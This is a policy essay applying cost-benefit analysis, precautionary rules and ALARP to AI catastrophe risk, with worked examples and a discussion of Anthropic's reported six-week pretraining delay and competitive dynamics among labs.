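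Governments don't need infinite harms or distant generations to justify large precautions, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They examined a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Their cautious calculation runs as follows:

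1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
2. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 deaths on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
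5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes without a disproportion factor and without counting anyone outside the United States. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. They imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious inputs, the package is not worthwhile if the true figure is below about 1 in 1,600. Their argument is therefore more persuasive for a broad programme, in which some measures will probably work, than for a single safeguard whose effect nobody has tested.

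Under their method, the result also depends heavily on whose deaths are counted. If a British regulator counted only British deaths in the invented case, and the victims were spread evenly around the world, the safeguard's value would fall by more than 99 per cent. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to spend about £11 million a year instead of £1.25 billion. Counting only domestic deaths may be understandable when a government spends its taxpayers' money, but is much harder to defend when a company imposes a risk on people in other countries.

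Shulman and Thornley oppose unlimited caution because very strict regulation of technology could deprive people of useful products and cures, and because they doubt that voters would support it for long. They prefer cost-benefit analysis partly because the public might accept the result.

### Precautionary rules

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, also sought a rule between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and unlimited caution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because both acting and not acting can be dangerous, so a rule against taking any risk forbids both. He proposed a narrower principle under which people who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe should lean towards the option with the least bad worst outcome (maximin), while still considering what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates.

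Maximin avoids arguments about whether *p* is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. But if the developer releases the model, the worst outcome is a million deaths with or without the invented safeguard, so maximin gives the developer no reason to add it, even though it would halve the chance of disaster. The rule favours withholding the model, unless withholding it could also lead to a million deaths, for example because doctors lacked a treatment that the model would have helped discover.

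HSE's older precautionary rule, which favoured any measure that seemed reasonable at first sight, is more useful than maximin for choosing safeguards. Under that rule, the developer would have to add the proposed safeguard unless its cost was clearly unreasonable. Maximin is better suited to the earlier decision about whether to build or release a model whose safeguards nobody trusts.

### What people lose while they wait

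Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that building it too fast is reckless.

Suppose that the invented model would save 5,000 lives a year through better medical research, and that the developer needs six weeks to add the safeguard. Waiting means about 580 fewer lives saved, but it also avoids six weeks of risk from the unprotected model. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, waiting prevents about 1,150 deaths on average, so it is better than immediate release. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, waiting prevents only about 12 deaths on average, so immediate release is better. The two options are equal at 1 in 200.

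With a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would require the developer to wait unless the delay caused more than ten times as many deaths as it prevented. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would therefore require waiting even though this would prevent about 115 deaths and cause about 580. Giving safety extra weight makes sense when a precaution costs a company money, but not when it causes other people's deaths. A regulator should subtract the lives lost through delay from the safety benefit, as HSE does with new risks that a precaution creates, and apply the factor only to what remains.

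Kent considered a similar objection, that strict limits ignore the benefits of physics experiments. He answered that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. He also proposed a test that replaces the small chance of catastrophe with the certainty of killing as many people as the risk would kill on average. One estimate for an American collider had put the chance of destroying the Earth below 1 in 50 million, which still allowed up to 120 deaths on average. Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

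With a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe, the hypothetical model would pass Kent's test only if the public would approve a product certain to kill 100 people a year. People do approve such products, including cars, when the benefits are large enough. The developer would therefore have to show what the benefits were, and could not rely on the catastrophe being unlikely.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

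A real case shows how hard it is to measure what a delay achieves. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

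The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Six weeks of work during the delay could still achieve Anthropic's stated aim of making one model safer and harder to steal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. The estimate measures how much extra time everyone else gets to prepare, which is very little.

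It also weakens the argument about lost benefits. If useful capabilities arrive at about the same time as dangerous ones, the public loses days of progress rather than six weeks. Anthropic then bears most of the loss, in revenue and in its position against rivals. Postponed revenue would count for little under HSE's draft rules, and society loses little when customers leave for good if a competitor serves them equally well.

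Repeated delays may have a larger effect. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its AI research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which Lifland estimates would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by about three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

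How much delay would be enough is still in dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. An ALARP calculation can't settle the dispute because they disagree about how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

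Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that blocking dangerous releases may come too late, since thieves could steal a company's research even if it never released the model. This is a good reason to apply an acceptability criterion before training and internal use, as Anthropic in effect did when it postponed pretraining.

### When competitors don't wait

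Under ALARP, whether the developer must add the safeguard can depend on its rivals. Suppose 90 per cent of potential attackers would switch to another company's model if the developer added the safeguard. The safeguard would then prevent only a tenth as many deaths. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the most the developer would have to spend falls from £1.25 billion to £125 million a year. If the safeguard cost £300 million, the developer could leave it out, and so could every competitor that reasoned the same way.

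Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, although all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. Under a rule that covered every developer, attackers would have no unprotected model to switch to, and the safeguard would again be worth £1.25 billion a year. Three developers could each spend £300 million on it, and the total of £900 million would still be below that figure. A precaution can therefore be reasonably practicable for the industry even when it is not for a single company.

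The same applies to delay. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training is some evidence against his view. But a company that waits alone can't stop its rivals from using the time to catch up.
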